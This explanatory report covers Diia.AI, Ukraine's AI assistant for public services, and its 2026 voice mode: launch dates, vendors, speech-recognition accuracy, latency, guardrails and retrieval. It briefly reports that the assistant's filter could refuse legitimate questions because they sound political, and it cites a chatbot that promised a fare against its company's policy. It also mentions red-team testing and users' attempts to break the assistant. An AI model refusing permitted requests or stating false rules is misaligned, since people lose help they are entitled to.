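# Voice in Diia.AI, Ukraine's AI agent for government services

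## Diia, Diia.AI and the voice launch of July 2026

Diia.AI is an AI assistant for public services in Ukraine, built into Diia, the state's platform for digital documents and services. People type what they need in a chat, and the assistant answers or, for a handful of services, completes the request itself. On 15 July 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation, which owns Diia, added a voice mode that lets people speak their requests and hear the replies. Voice mode runs on Diia's website, the Diia portal. A deputy minister wrote that day as if it also ran in Diia's mobile app, but on balance, the evidence suggests it does not.

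According to the ministry's announcement, *Just say your request* (2026), voice stays off until the user confirms it in the settings. The user then presses a button marked with a sound wave, either on the portal's home page or in an open chat, and speaks. The assistant reads its answer aloud and also shows it as text, which stays in the chat history. A filter removes background noise while the user talks, and an animated wave on the screen moves with the user's intonation. *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations*, by Kitsoft, the Ukrainian company that built the feature with the ministry, adds that the user must also grant access to the microphone. People can mix speech and typing in one conversation, and after any answer they can leave a like, a dislike or a comment for the developers.

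The ministry said users could ask Diia.AI to explain the services on the portal, find information about their sole proprietorship (the form in which a self-employed person registers a business), check their insurance record (the periods for which they have paid social contributions), or order an income certificate. Only the last request produces a new official document. All four were already available by typing, and the ministry says the voice mode does whatever the regular chat does, so the launch gave people a new way to reach existing services.

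### Diia, its portal and its app

The word *diia* means "action" in Ukrainian, according to Frolova's *Ukraine Launches World's First AI Assistant for Government Services via Diia*. It is also short for *Derzhava i Ya*, "the state and me", according to The Gaze's *Ukraine to Launch AI Assistant in Diia App, Pioneering AI-Driven Governance*, which counted more than 100 services in 2025. The ministry built the app in 2019 and 2020. Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister of digital transformation, wrote in 24 Канал's *Дія стає ближчою* (2026) that the app began by showing basic documents on a phone and that people now even marry through it by video link. GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI* puts the number of Diia users at more than 23 million, while InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026) puts it at 24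 million.

Diia.AI offers different services on the portal and in the app. On the portal it issues income certificates. In the app it issues residence certificates for adults and children and helps people pay traffic fines, as the ministry set out in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The services a person can get by speaking therefore depend on where voice works.

The ministry calls Diia.AI an AI agent, meaning that it carries out tasks as well as answering questions. When someone asks for an income certificate, Diia.AI orders it and the document arrives in the person's account and by email, whereas a chatbot would only explain where to apply. Ukraine's national contact point described Diia.AI in much the same terms in *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies. Kitsoft's chief executive, Oleksandr Iefremov, told GovInsider that the step from chatbot to agent was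 feasible because developers assemble the services on a low-code platform, largely from ready-made parts, and store them in a standard way that makes clear what information each service needs.

By that definition the portal's assistant is an agent for one document and, for everything else in the July announcement, a chatbot with access to some personal records. The ministry has a much larger ambition, which it calls an "agentic state". Danylo Tsvok, who was its chief AI officer, explained the phrase in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically*. He said AI agents would handle a citizen's dealings with the authorities from start to finish and anticipate what the citizen needs. For example, a parent who wrote "I've had a baby" would get the necessary steps and an offer to apply for a support package. In July 2026 Kitsoft still described such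 scenarios as plans for later, once more state registers (the official databases behind the documents) are connected to the assistant.

The ministry and Kitsoft call Diia.AI the first of its kind in the world. Kitsoft also says that Guinness World Records has recognised it as the first government AI assistant to provide public services at the national level. Being first does not indicate how many services the assistant can perform or how well it performs them.

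### From the plan to the voice mode

When the ministry first announced an assistant for Diia in early 2025, it already planned for it to take spoken requests, according to ZN.UA's *Дія.АI навчилася розуміти голосові запити користувачів*. In May, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, told a technology conference that a beta test would open on the portal in June and that voice would come later. He argued that ChatGPT and similar products had changed what people expect of software, and that "we need to transform Diia into an AI product". His example, in the ministry's report *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025), was a person who writes that a rocket has hit their house. The agent would work out that the person needs eRestore, a state service for such cases, ask for photographs and send the application to the commission.

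The portal version opened on 1 September 2025. Fedorov and his team showed it to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy that day, and Fedorov said the income certificate would be available "starting today", according to the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). Later accounts are less precise. Kitsoft gives only the month, and the interviewer in РБК-Україна's *Міф про вибори в "Дії" та нові сервіси на літо* spoke of the portal assistant as running since "last summer". The date of 1 September is preferable because the president's office published its account that day and Frolova gives the same date for Fedorov's Telegram announcement. This version was an open beta, a public test of unfinished software, in which people logged in to the portal and typed. The ministry promised more documents by the end of the year and an app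 version after that, as UNN reported in *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*.

The ministry worked on speech in parallel. Its partnership with ElevenLabs, a voice technology company, began in September 2025, according to GovInsider. The partnership's first product was a prototype voice for a "digital twin" of Fedorov, a chatbot modelled on the minister. Tsvok presented the first versions of services with voice at the company's London summit in February 2026, the ministry reported in *Ukrainians will be able to communicate with the government by voice* (2026).

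Diia.AI reached the app on 14 May 2026, when Oleksandr Borniakov was acting minister. The app version was again an open beta and worked by written chat. The ministry told users to update the app, tap the Diia.AI icon and write what they needed. Borniakov also had a second voice project under way. He announced that year that an AI consultant with a voice from ElevenLabs would give advice on the ministry's telephone hotline around the clock, as dev.ua's *The state gets a voice* reported. The hotline consultant is easy to confuse with the voice mode in Diia.AI, but the two are separate.

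Voice became available on the portal two months after the app launch and fourteen months after Fedorov's plan. It is unclear whether Borniakov or Oksana Ferchuk headed the ministry that day. The ministry named no minister in its July announcement, and Ferchuk was in charge by 12 August, when InternetUA reported on an interview with her.

### Portal or app?

The ministry wrote on 15 July that it had taught "the artificial intelligence on the Diia portal to communicate by voice". Kitsoft, which made the microphone controls, and ZN.UA, in a news report that afternoon, also said the feature was on the portal.

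Koval's column, published the same day, gives a different account. She told readers of 24 Канал to press a microphone instead of typing on a smartphone screen. Under a heading about Diia.AI "in your smartphone", she listed what people could already ask the mobile assistant to do by voice: check traffic fines, pull up a child's birth certificate, share a car's registration document or donate to the armed forces. As a deputy minister, she should know what her ministry has released, so the column is hard to dismiss.

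The claim that voice reached the app in July is probably wrong, or at least premature. Six weeks earlier, Koval had told РБК-Україна, in answer to a question about the portal, that voice was the next big improvement. Her column also mixes up the portal and app versions of the assistant, since one of its examples is a spoken request for an income certificate, which is a portal service. The best evidence is an October update in which the ministry said that voice worked on the portal and set a target of the end of 2026 for the app, as EconoTimes reported in *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026). The ministry would have had no reason to set that target if it had already added voice to the app in July.

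EconoTimes gave neither the title nor the exact day of that update, so the target is second-hand. As of early December 2026 there was no public sign that voice had reached the app. The ministry's record on earlier dates suggests some caution about this target. The portal test that Fedorov had promised for June 2025 opened in September. The extra documents due on the portal by the end of 2025 were apparently still missing in June 2026. That month РБК-Україна asked Koval when the portal's chat would issue anything besides the income certificate, and she replied by talking about voice.

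The portal and the app were easy to mix up because the portal is a website that a phone can open. InternetUA's *Голосовий помічник у Дія.AI* (2026) describes users starting from the portal and then reading the answer on the screen of a "smartphone or computer", which is compatible with a browser but sounds like an app. While he was minister, Fedorov had also promised voice requests specifically in the mobile application, as Komersant Ukrainian reported in *Voice to public services*. The summary at the top of РБК-Україна's June interview combined two of Koval's answers in one sentence, putting the voice feature she had promised for the portal next to the number of people who had used the assistant in the app.

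Voice went first to the portal version of the assistant, which has a much smaller audience than the app version. The ministry counted some 350,000 users on the portal since autumn 2025, and 3 million in the app in the assistant's first month there. The portal version also doesn't list residence certificates or traffic fines among its services, and people who want either from the app's assistant still have to type.

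### Who built it and who paid

According to GovInsider, ElevenLabs supplies the technology for Diia.AI's voice mode and Kitsoft supplies the software around it. The ministry named ElevenLabs as its partner without mentioning Kitsoft, while Kitsoft credited itself and the ministry but not ElevenLabs. *Ukraine adds voice AI to public services* (Andrews, 2026) gives the same credits as Kitsoft.

GovInsider also credits Kitsoft with developing the digital architecture of Diia as a whole, which is more than the company claims for this project. Kitsoft lists its work as the assistant's interface on the portal, switching between speech and text, handling microphone permission and connecting the assistant to Diia's services. It had earlier built the assistant's technical base on Liquio, its low-code platform.

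Google supplies the language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to generate text in reply to text. When the ministry launched the app version in May, it described Google's model, Gemini, as the technological core of the assistant. The ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* also lists Meta, NVIDIA and Deloitte as partners, alongside Google and ElevenLabs, but that list covers its AI programme in general, and neither the ministry nor Kitsoft said those three had a role in the voice mode.

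Foreign aid contributed to the app version. The ministry credited "expert support" from UK DIGIT, a project that Eurasia Foundation runs with British development money, and also credited EGAP, a Swiss-Ukrainian programme that East Europe Foundation runs. It gave no amounts for either. The funding for voice is less clear. A note at the foot of the July announcement mentions British money, but it concerns the website where the ministry publishes its AI news. When presenting the voice mode, neither the ministry nor Kitsoft gave a cost, named a funder or said whether ElevenLabs charges the state for its technology.

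## How speech is turned into a request and the answer into speech

When someone speaks to Diia.AI, software probably converts the speech into text, passes the text to Google's Gemini and converts Gemini's written answer back into speech. Engineers call this a cascade. ElevenLabs does the speech synthesis. It most likely does the speech recognition too, although neither the company nor the ministry has said so outright. There is no public error rate for the finished feature. The closest evidence comes from tests of similar systems, the better of which get roughly three to six words in a hundred wrong on recordings of clear Ukrainian sentences read aloud.

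Diia.AI's voice feature probably uses a cascade of separate models, since Google supplies the language model and the ministry's July announcement credits ElevenLabs with the speech synthesis. Some newer models take in sound and produce sound directly, so they would not need separate synthesis.

### From the microphone to a finished sentence

To use voice mode, a user must give permission in Diia's settings and allow microphone access in the browser. When they presented the feature, neither the ministry nor Kitsoft said how long voice recordings are kept.

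The noise filter comes next. The ministry has not said who made it or whether it runs on the user's device or on a server. InternetUA instead attributed the ability to work in noisy places to recognition algorithms. A filter changes the sound before recognition starts and can remove parts of the speech if it is too aggressive, whereas a recogniser that copes with noise works on the unfiltered sound.

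The system then has to decide when the person has finished speaking. Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has explained how Diia.AI does this. The simplest method is to wait for silence, which AdTech Today's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime* describes as a feature of the live recognition model ElevenLabs released in November 2025. But people also pause in the middle of a request. If the system waits too briefly, it will cut off someone who says "I need a certificate for..." and stops to remember the year. A longer wait delays the reply to everyone else. According to ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text for Captions and Editable Transcripts*, its newer model, Scribe v3 Live, has turn detection that can tell when a caller has finished.

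Users of the French company Mistral's voice mode can choose to send the transcript of their speech automatically or review it first, according to the company's *Use Voice mode*. Diia.AI seems to send it automatically, since the ministry describes the user speaking and the assistant processing the request at once. If so, users find out about a misheard word only from the answer, and if they asked for a document, the assistant may already have ordered it.

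### Who turns the words into text?

In July the ministry thanked ElevenLabs for its "advanced speech synthesis technology" but did not mention speech recognition. InternetUA wrote that evening that ElevenLabs' technology lets users both ask questions aloud and receive answers, but its article reworks the ministry's text, so it adds little evidence. GovInsider's statement that ElevenLabs powers the "voice features" could refer to speech recognition, synthesis or both.

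The partnership's history is better evidence. Its first product, the voice of Fedorov's digital double, was synthesized speech. According to ElevenLabs' *Ukrainian Public Services Will Speak Through AI*, the double could also accept spoken messages, but the company claimed only to have given it a voice.

Accounts of when the partnership started differ because they refer to different events. It is best dated to September 2025, when Fedorov announced it at the IT Arena conference, as Glavnoe's *Ministry of Digital Transformation launches partnership with ElevenLabs* (2025) reported on 27 September. The double was already running by then, so the two sides must have begun work earlier. The ministry's *Voice AI in Diia* (2025) reported on 6 November that Fedorov had met ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, to agree on future cooperation. ElevenLabs' *Building the first agentic government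 with Ukraine* treats a memorandum that the company signed with Fedorov in Kyiv as the beginning. This formal agreement probably dates from the same November, when ElevenLabs staff visited the city.

ElevenLabs left engineers in Kyiv to work with the ministry's engineers. Oswin Kruger Ruiz, who leads the company's public-sector engineering, recalled the November meetings at its London summit in February 2026. He said he had expected to talk about theory, but the Ukrainian engineers had already connected their software to ElevenLabs' systems and built early versions of the agents. GoTranscript's *Ukraine's Diia App Powers a New 'Agentic State'* records that conversation and the demonstration Tsvok played to the audience. In the demonstration, a user complains that power cuts keep stopping the lift in their building, and the assistant finds a state programme that helps apartment buildings buy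 generators and batteries. The user then asks for an income certificate for "the quarter that was before the previous one", and the assistant orders it for the third quarter of 2025.

That was the right quarter, and the phrase is awkward to get right. But the ministry chose the recording, so it shows what the pilot could do but not how often it failed. Tsvok told the audience that the pilot put ElevenLabs' functions into the portal and that voice would follow there within about a month, but it took five months.

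ElevenLabs probably handles both speech recognition and synthesis. It sells the two together in a product for building voice agents, and the ministry's engineers were building agents on its systems. Buying recognition elsewhere would have meant extra work for no obvious gain. The main alternative is Google, which already supplies the language model and has its own live transcription model. A plain statement from the ministry would be better evidence than this inference, and would also let people know which company receives their voice.

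### From text to Gemini and back to speech

In a cascade, Gemini receives only text, much as if the user had typed it, without the tone of voice. The animated wave on the portal's screen does not show that the assistant takes intonation into account. Gemini also receives any recognition errors. If the transcript has the wrong year, Gemini cannot check the recording and has only the context to suggest an error.

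The answer comes back as text, which the synthesiser must pronounce correctly. This is difficult in Ukrainian. Years and sums appear in the text as digits, but the spoken number needs the right ending for its grammatical case, and Ukrainian has seven cases. Stress can also change a word's meaning, but writing does not normally mark it. For example, *замок* means "castle" or "lock" depending on which syllable is stressed. The ministry says ElevenLabs' synthesis makes the dialogue feel natural, but it has given no test results. The portal also shows the answer as text, so a user who mishears a date can read it, though this is less help to people who chose voice because they can't easily read a screen.

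### How to count recognition errors

Researchers usually score recognition by word error rate, as in *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper* (2025). They compare the machine's transcript with a correct one and count three kinds of mistake: a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution), a missing word (a deletion) and an extra word (an insertion). Then

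word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Word error rate treats every word as equally important, but in a request for an official document a few words matter far more than the rest. In an invented example, a user says "please order my income certificate for last year", and the transcript has "this" instead of "last". That is one error in eight words, or 12.5%, and the assistant orders the wrong document. If the transcript had dropped "please" instead, the error rate would also be 12.5%, but the user would never notice.

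Word error rate also penalises languages like Ukrainian, because a word with one wrong ending counts as entirely wrong. *w2v-xls-r-uk* (Smoliakov, 2025) reports a word error rate of 20.24% for an openly available Ukrainian model, but a character error rate of only 3.64%. Most of the letters were right, so a language model could probably still work out much of what the speaker wanted. Some testers now use a "semantic" error rate, which tries to count only the mistakes that change the meaning. ElevenLabs advertises its live model with that measure, so its figures are not directly comparable with ordinary word error rates.

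### Results for Ukrainian

Most published tests use two collections of recordings. In Common Voice, volunteers read sentences into their own microphones, and in FLEURS, people read a fixed set of sentences in about a hundred languages. ElevenLabs' *Free Ukrainian Speech to Text Transcription* gives results for Scribe v1, the first version of the company's recogniser, and for several competitors. *BuzzASR* (2026) compared models built for single languages with general ones. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, includes a list of scores that Ukrainian speech developers compiled. All three sources include Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser.

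| System | Recordings | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v1 | FLEURS | 3.1% or 3.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Scribe v1 | Common Voice | 5.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Gemini Flash 2 | FLEURS | 4.0% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper large-v3 | FLEURS | 9.5% | ElevenLabs |
| Whisper | Common Voice and FLEURS | 3.21% | *BuzzASR* |
| Best *BuzzASR* model | Common Voice and FLEURS | 2.57% | *BuzzASR* |
| Whisper large-v2 | Common Voice 10 | 13.72% | Ecosyste.ms |
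| Whisper large-v3 | Common Voice 10 | 20.53% | Ecosyste.ms |

ElevenLabs gives two slightly different FLEURS figures for the same model in the same place, without explanation. Whisper's reported error rates vary much more, from about 3% to more than 20%, which is a reason to be wary of quoting a single number for "Ukrainian speech recognition". The recordings differ, and the model versions may too. Testers also standardise the text differently before they compare it, and the error rate rises quickly if differences in capitals or commas count as errors. *BuzzASR* standardised the text for most systems but not for two, which had error rates of 45% and 99%.

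A speech recogniser with a low word error rate can still make mistakes in a sizeable share of requests. If the one in Diia.AI got 3.5% of words wrong and the errors fell at random, about a quarter of eight-word requests would contain at least one. In practice, errors cluster in difficult recordings, so fewer requests would contain errors, and many of those errors would be harmless.

The figures for Scribe v1 are also out of date. By the time voice reached the portal, ElevenLabs had released Scribe v2 Realtime, which is made for live conversation. Techlomedia's *ElevenLabs launches Scribe v2 Realtime with lightning fast multilingual live transcription* (2025) gives its accuracy on FLEURS as 93.5%, but this is an average over 30 languages, and accuracy for Ukrainian could be higher or lower. ElevenLabs says Scribe v3 Live makes 43% fewer errors than v2 Realtime. It is unclear which version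 of Scribe, if any, the portal uses.

Companies' rankings of their own products are limited evidence of which model is best. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) ranks its model first on FLEURS, ahead of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, with an average error rate of 5.2% over 60 languages. ElevenLabs' own comparison, also over 60 languages, gave error rates of 7.5% for Microsoft's model and 6.5% for Scribe v3. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) lists Ukrainian among the model's languages, but neither company's comparison gives a separate figure for it.

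### Surzhyk, dialect and noise

People speak differently when they ask the state for something than when they volunteer to read sentences aloud. Many Ukrainians mix Ukrainian and Russian, a mixture called surzhyk. *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025) describes how speakers put Russian words, particularly nouns, into otherwise Ukrainian sentences. The words in the two languages are often similar, such as *пиріг* (Ukrainian) and *пирог* (Russian) for pie.

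There appears to be no published word error rate for spoken surzhyk, perhaps partly because it is hard to define a correct transcript. *Study of Language Identification Task on the Token Level* (2026), which dealt with written text, found that even human annotators sometimes struggled to decide whether a word in a mixed sentence was Ukrainian or Russian.

Tests of other language mixtures give some idea of the risk. *CoSE-E* (2026) found significantly more errors in mixed speech than in single-language speech in 39 of 62 comparisons. Whisper did so badly that the study reported its results separately. Without a language setting, Whisper picked one of the two languages and translated the rest into English. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 recordings that mixed English with Yoruba, a West African language. Almost all the systems got more than 97%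 of the Yoruba words wrong but did far better on the English ones.

Surzhyk should be an easier case than that, because Ukrainian and Russian are related and developers have plenty of recordings of both. A Russian word may also cause no problem if the recogniser transcribes it correctly, since a language model will interpret both *spravka* and *dovidka* as "certificate". But the recogniser could replace the Russian word with a similar Ukrainian one that has another meaning, and an overall score could easily miss this. In *PIER*, Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers further on speech in each language separately. The total error rate on mixed speech fell even though the recognisers made more errors on the switched words. They proposed scoring those words on their own, which would be a sensible test for Diia.AI too.

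Hugging Face's *Can Voice Agents Handle Bilingual Customers?* (2026) compared seven recognisers on bilingual customer-service speech, and ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led on most measures, according to ConfigDeck's summary. But the testers generated the speech with ElevenLabs' own synthesiser, which may have made it unusually easy for Scribe v2 to recognise. Synthetic voices also do not hesitate or mumble the way people do.

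*Scaling ASR for Hutsul Dialect* (Orlovskyi, Guzii and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on dialect. The researchers collected 60.63 hours of speech from 40 speakers of Hutsul, a dialect of the Carpathian mountains, and trained a recogniser on it. The recogniser got 3.24% of characters wrong for speakers like those in the training data, but between 5.33% and 17.24% for other groups of speakers. The share of wrong words would normally be higher. To prepare the transcripts, the researchers first ran recordings through ElevenLabs, but they evidently did not think its output good enough, because they then corrected it with a dialect-aware language model.

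The ministry makes its boldest promise about noise, but there is no Ukrainian measurement to check it against. Tests of Scribe v2 in English by Superwhisper, which makes dictation software, show how much the recording matters. The error rate was 2.8% for Australians reading sentences in the Common Voice collection, 9.5% for spontaneous English and 11.0% for recordings of meetings. The last two differ from the first in more than noise, because people also interrupt each other and leave sentences unfinished. Someone using Diia.AI on a busy street will probably see results closer to those for meetings than to those for read sentences.

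Diia's services use a limited vocabulary, so the ministry could easily improve transcription by giving Scribe a list of names and terms to spell correctly. Scribe accepts up to 1,000 of them. The ministry has not said whether it supplies such a list.

### What delay does to a conversation

In conversation, people usually reply within about a fifth of a second. After a second or two of silence, a speaker starts to wonder whether they were heard. Many will repeat the question, and a system that is still recording may treat the repetition as a new request or as an interruption of its answer. Delays matter much less in text chat, where people don't expect a reply within a second.

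ElevenLabs gives a median delay of 150 milliseconds for Scribe v3 Live and claimed a shorter delay for Scribe v2 Realtime. Superwhisper measured a wait of 0.86 seconds for text from the ordinary Scribe v2, which works on finished recordings. Recognition is only part of the user's wait. In an invented example, the system might take 0.7 seconds to confirm that the user has stopped speaking, 0.15 seconds to finish the transcript, 2 seconds to get Gemini's answer and 0.3 seconds to start speaking. Recognition would account for about a twentieth of the total 3.15 seconds, so making it faster would barely help. Starting to read out the first sentence while Gemini is still writing the rest would shorten the wait much more.

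No one has published response times for Diia.AI. The ministry says users hear the answer instantly, while Koval wrote in her column for 24 Канал that it takes seconds, which is more believable. In both London demonstrations, the assistant spoke while the user waited. On the portal, it said it was checking what resources were available, and in a demonstration of the digital ministry's hotline, it asked the caller to wait a few seconds. This is a common and useful technique because the caller at least knows that the system has received the question.

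### The employment service's telephone assistant

Six days after the portal launch, the Ministry of Economy and Environment announced an assistant, also built with ElevenLabs, that answers phone calls to the State Employment Service. It was already running as a pilot. It is meant mainly to take calls when human operators can't, such as at night, on weekends and during air raid alerts. During working hours it answers some routine questions and leaves the harder ones to operators.

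*Ministry of Economy Launches Ukraine's First AI Voice Assistant* (2026) gives results for the ministry's assistant that are not available for Diia.AI's voice mode. The assistant handled nearly 2,700 calls, including almost all calls outside business hours or during alerts, and took about 20% of routine inquiries during working hours. The average response time fell to 18 seconds. The ministry did not define that figure, but it must mean how long callers wait for their call to be answered, since few people would stay on the line if they had to wait 18 seconds after every question.

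These numbers count the calls the assistant handled, including any in which it misunderstood the caller or gave a wrong answer, so they don't measure its accuracy. The ministry has not published how many callers hung up, asked for a person or called again. It plans to increase the number of calls from around 4,000 a month to 80,000, and said it would evaluate the pilot before extending the approach to other services.

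Speech is harder to handle over the telephone than on the portal. Phone lines often carry a narrower range of sound than a laptop's microphone picks up, which makes similar consonants harder to tell apart. Callers also can't read the answer on a screen. In the London hotline demonstration, a caller asked how to verify a Starlink satellite terminal and heard a list of serial numbers, documents and an office to visit. On the portal that list would stay in the chat, but a caller has to write it down or remember it. However, the ministry says the employment service's assistant answers questions and issues no documents, so a misheard word should lead to a wrong answer rather than a wrong certificate.

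## How the assistant produces an answer

Once software has turned speech into text, Diia.AI probably handles a spoken request like a typed one. A filter checks the request, the assistant works out which service the person needs, a search finds passages about that service, and Gemini writes an answer from them. It is unclear whether anything checks the answer before the user sees it, or which version of Gemini writes it. The ministry named Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025, but Google withdrew that model on 1 June 2026, so Diia.AI must now use a different version. Users can rate each answer, but a rating doesn't change the next answer.

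### The filter

Every request passes through a guardrail, a filter that blocks harmful or suspicious text, according to Fedorov's *Diia.AI*, an article from the week the portal version opened. The assistant also declines questions unrelated to public services. At the launch, Diia's team gave the examples of asking for a cat's name or a tom yum soup recipe, according to dev.ua's *Say 'Hello' to 'Diia.AI'*. razomua.media's *The State Learned to Listen* says the assistant also declines questions about politics and the war. It warns that the assistant could reject a legitimate question because it sounds political, such as one about payments for displaced people in occupied areas, but it reports no case of this.

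Filters like this usually give each message a score and block those above a threshold. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful messages, but also more harmless ones. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were harmful, and the filter blocked 95% of those and 2% of the rest, it would block 95 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the blocked messages would be harmless. The ministry has not published either rate for Diia.AI.

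The developers built the protections against manipulation specifically for Ukrainian, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. This was probably necessary, because a filter that works in English may miss the same request in Ukrainian or surzhyk. Dmytro Ovcharenko, the ministry's chief technology officer for AI, said in dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS* that very few people had experience testing AI assistants in Ukrainian, and that surzhyk made the work harder.

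### Attempts to make it misbehave

Before the portal launch, the ministry's red team (people who attack their own organisation's system to find its weak points) tried every kind of attack it could think of. The team had a test set of 50,000 to 60,000 messages. Testing, including tests of speed and general security, took about four times as much effort as development. The ministry then used the same method on its other AI products, such as the assistants for its education and business sites.

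Users began trying to break the assistant on the day of its release, according to the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025), which summarises an interview Ovcharenko gave to DOU, a Ukrainian site for software developers. In May 2026, the day after the app launch, Borniakov told a conference that "people just sat and attacked us" and that a very large part of the requests on the portal were such attempts. dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us* reported that the developers had responded by adding another guardrail and that the attempts had since eased somewhat.

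It is hard to know how much of this was hostile, because Borniakov gave no count and the examples he quoted ("Give me this", "Tell me about that") could have come from someone curious or confused. His account also concerns the portal before the app version opened, so it isn't evidence about the app or voice launches. Still, for his 2026 talk *AI as a Product*, Denys Korovin, who manages AI products at the ministry's AI centre, promised to explain how the team repels such attempts.

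Guardrails of this kind make misuse harder but don't rule it out, because people can phrase a request in more ways than the developers can test. This is one reason for the gateway, a separate barrier meant to keep personal data away from Gemini whatever the user writes.

### Working out what the person wants

People rarely know the official name of the service they need, so the assistant has to match their description to a service. According to Kitsoft's technical account in Digital State UA's *Diia.AI*, software removes personal data from the request and sends the model only its essence, such as "the user wants to open a business" or "the user needs information about a tax group". The assistant starts the order if the person wants a document that Diia.AI can issue, but has to find the relevant rules if they want advice.

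Kitsoft does not explain how the software reduces a message to its essence before the language model has interpreted it. Apolitical gives a clearer account, in which the software replaces identifying details with neutral placeholders and the model receives the rest of the message. The difference matters if, for example, someone writes that they live in a damaged flat that belongs to their brother. With placeholders, Gemini would still receive the information that the person is not the owner. A summary such as "the user wants compensation for a damaged home" would omit it, and the answer may depend on it.

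Some requests are too vague for either method. Korovin's talk also covered why people struggle to write good requests and how the team guides them with "hybrid interfaces", which presumably means buttons or menus alongside the chat. Buttons are less helpful to someone who is listening instead of looking at the screen, but a spoken follow-up question would also help them clarify the request.

### Why a language model can state a false rule

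A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next piece is, given the question and the answer so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | question, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

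Here w₁ to wₙ are the pieces of the answer, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. Models still get a great deal right because true statements tend to be common in their training text.

Rules for public services are hard for a language model because many of them look alike. Suppose a scheme gives people 90 days to apply, but few web pages mention it. The most likely continuation of "you must apply within" may well be "30 days", because so many other official rules have that limit. The model will then write "30 days" in the same confident style as a correct answer, so the reader can't tell from the wording that it is wrong. The Dejargonizer, a technology podcast, mentions a well-known example in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a bereavement fare that went against the airline's policy.

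Fedorov warned users that Diia.AI may answer identical questions differently. He presented this as flexibility, saying the assistant adapts to wording and context, and compared it to a well-read expert rather than an encyclopedia. When the wording is identical, the difference must come from the earlier conversation or from chance, since most systems choose each piece of text with some randomness. Differences in phrasing are harmless, but if two people in the same situation are given different deadlines, at least one of the deadlines is wrong.

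### How retrieval helps

The developers rely mainly on retrieval to keep the assistant from inventing rules. The software finds relevant passages in a store of approved texts and gives them to Gemini with the request. In *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk about building Diia.AI, Ovcharenko listed unpredictable invented answers among the problems his team had faced and said it used retrieval to fight misinformation. Korovin also said the portal's assistant uses retrieval.

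In a typical system, software splits the texts into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to each request and then measures how well the request matches every passage:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

In this formula, q is the list for the request and d is the list for a passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for the size of the numbers. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The few passages with the highest scores go to Gemini with an instruction to base the answer on them. The ministry has not said which search method Diia.AI uses, but Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists several embedding models on the platform where the ministry runs Gemini.

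Retrieval changes the probabilities of the model's next words. If the passage contains "90 days", that becomes by far the most likely ending for the sentence about the deadline. Retrieval also lets the developers correct an answer by editing a text, without changing the model.

A speaker on The Stack Overflow Podcast said that even when given the facts, the best models had made things up about 5% of the time a year earlier, and that Gemini 2.0 had cut this to 0.8% or 0.9%. This is encouraging for Diia.AI, which started out on a model from the same family. But the figures don't cover cases where retrieval fails to give the model the right facts.

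An outdated text is the hardest failure to spot. If a rule changes and nobody updates the description, Gemini will repeat the old rule, and comparing the answer with its source would show no error. The texts that need updating cover many services. The ministry said in October 2025 that the assistant could advise on more than 200, but by March 2026 it put the figure at more than 150. It has not published a list of the approved texts or said how often anyone reviews them.

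The search can also find the wrong passage, especially when two services have similar descriptions. When the texts don't answer a question, the search will still return the closest passage unless the developers have set a minimum score, and Gemini may answer with a plausible rule from its training. It would be better for the assistant to say that it has no answer and send the person to Diia's support team, which the developers kept on after the launch.

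These risks add up. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of the texts are current, the search finds the right passage 95% of the time, and Gemini follows the passage 99% of the time. If the three are independent, about 92% of answers (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99) avoid all three problems, and 8 in 100 are at risk. A perfect language model would remove only about 1 of those 8, while better texts and better search would remove many more.

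Fedorov wrote in his article that the assistant forms replies from "its entire corpus of trained knowledge", and that the developers had fine-tuned Gemini (trained it further) on material from Diia and its business and education sites. He didn't mention retrieval. Ovcharenko and Korovin are better sources on this point because they worked on the system. The accounts are compatible, since a team can fine-tune a model and still give it passages to answer from.

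### An example: a damaged home

Fedorov's example of matching a service to a situation is a damaged home, for which the assistant should suggest the state compensation scheme eRestoration (which the ministry has also translated as eRestore). Suppose a woman opens voice mode and says, "An explosion broke our windows and part of the roof. What help can we get?"

The guardrail has to let this through, even though the assistant declines questions about the war. The first OECD entry, *Diia AI Assistant*, describes the scheme as being for homes damaged by military action, so a filter that blocked words such as "explosion" or "shelling" would reject requests from many of the people the scheme is for.

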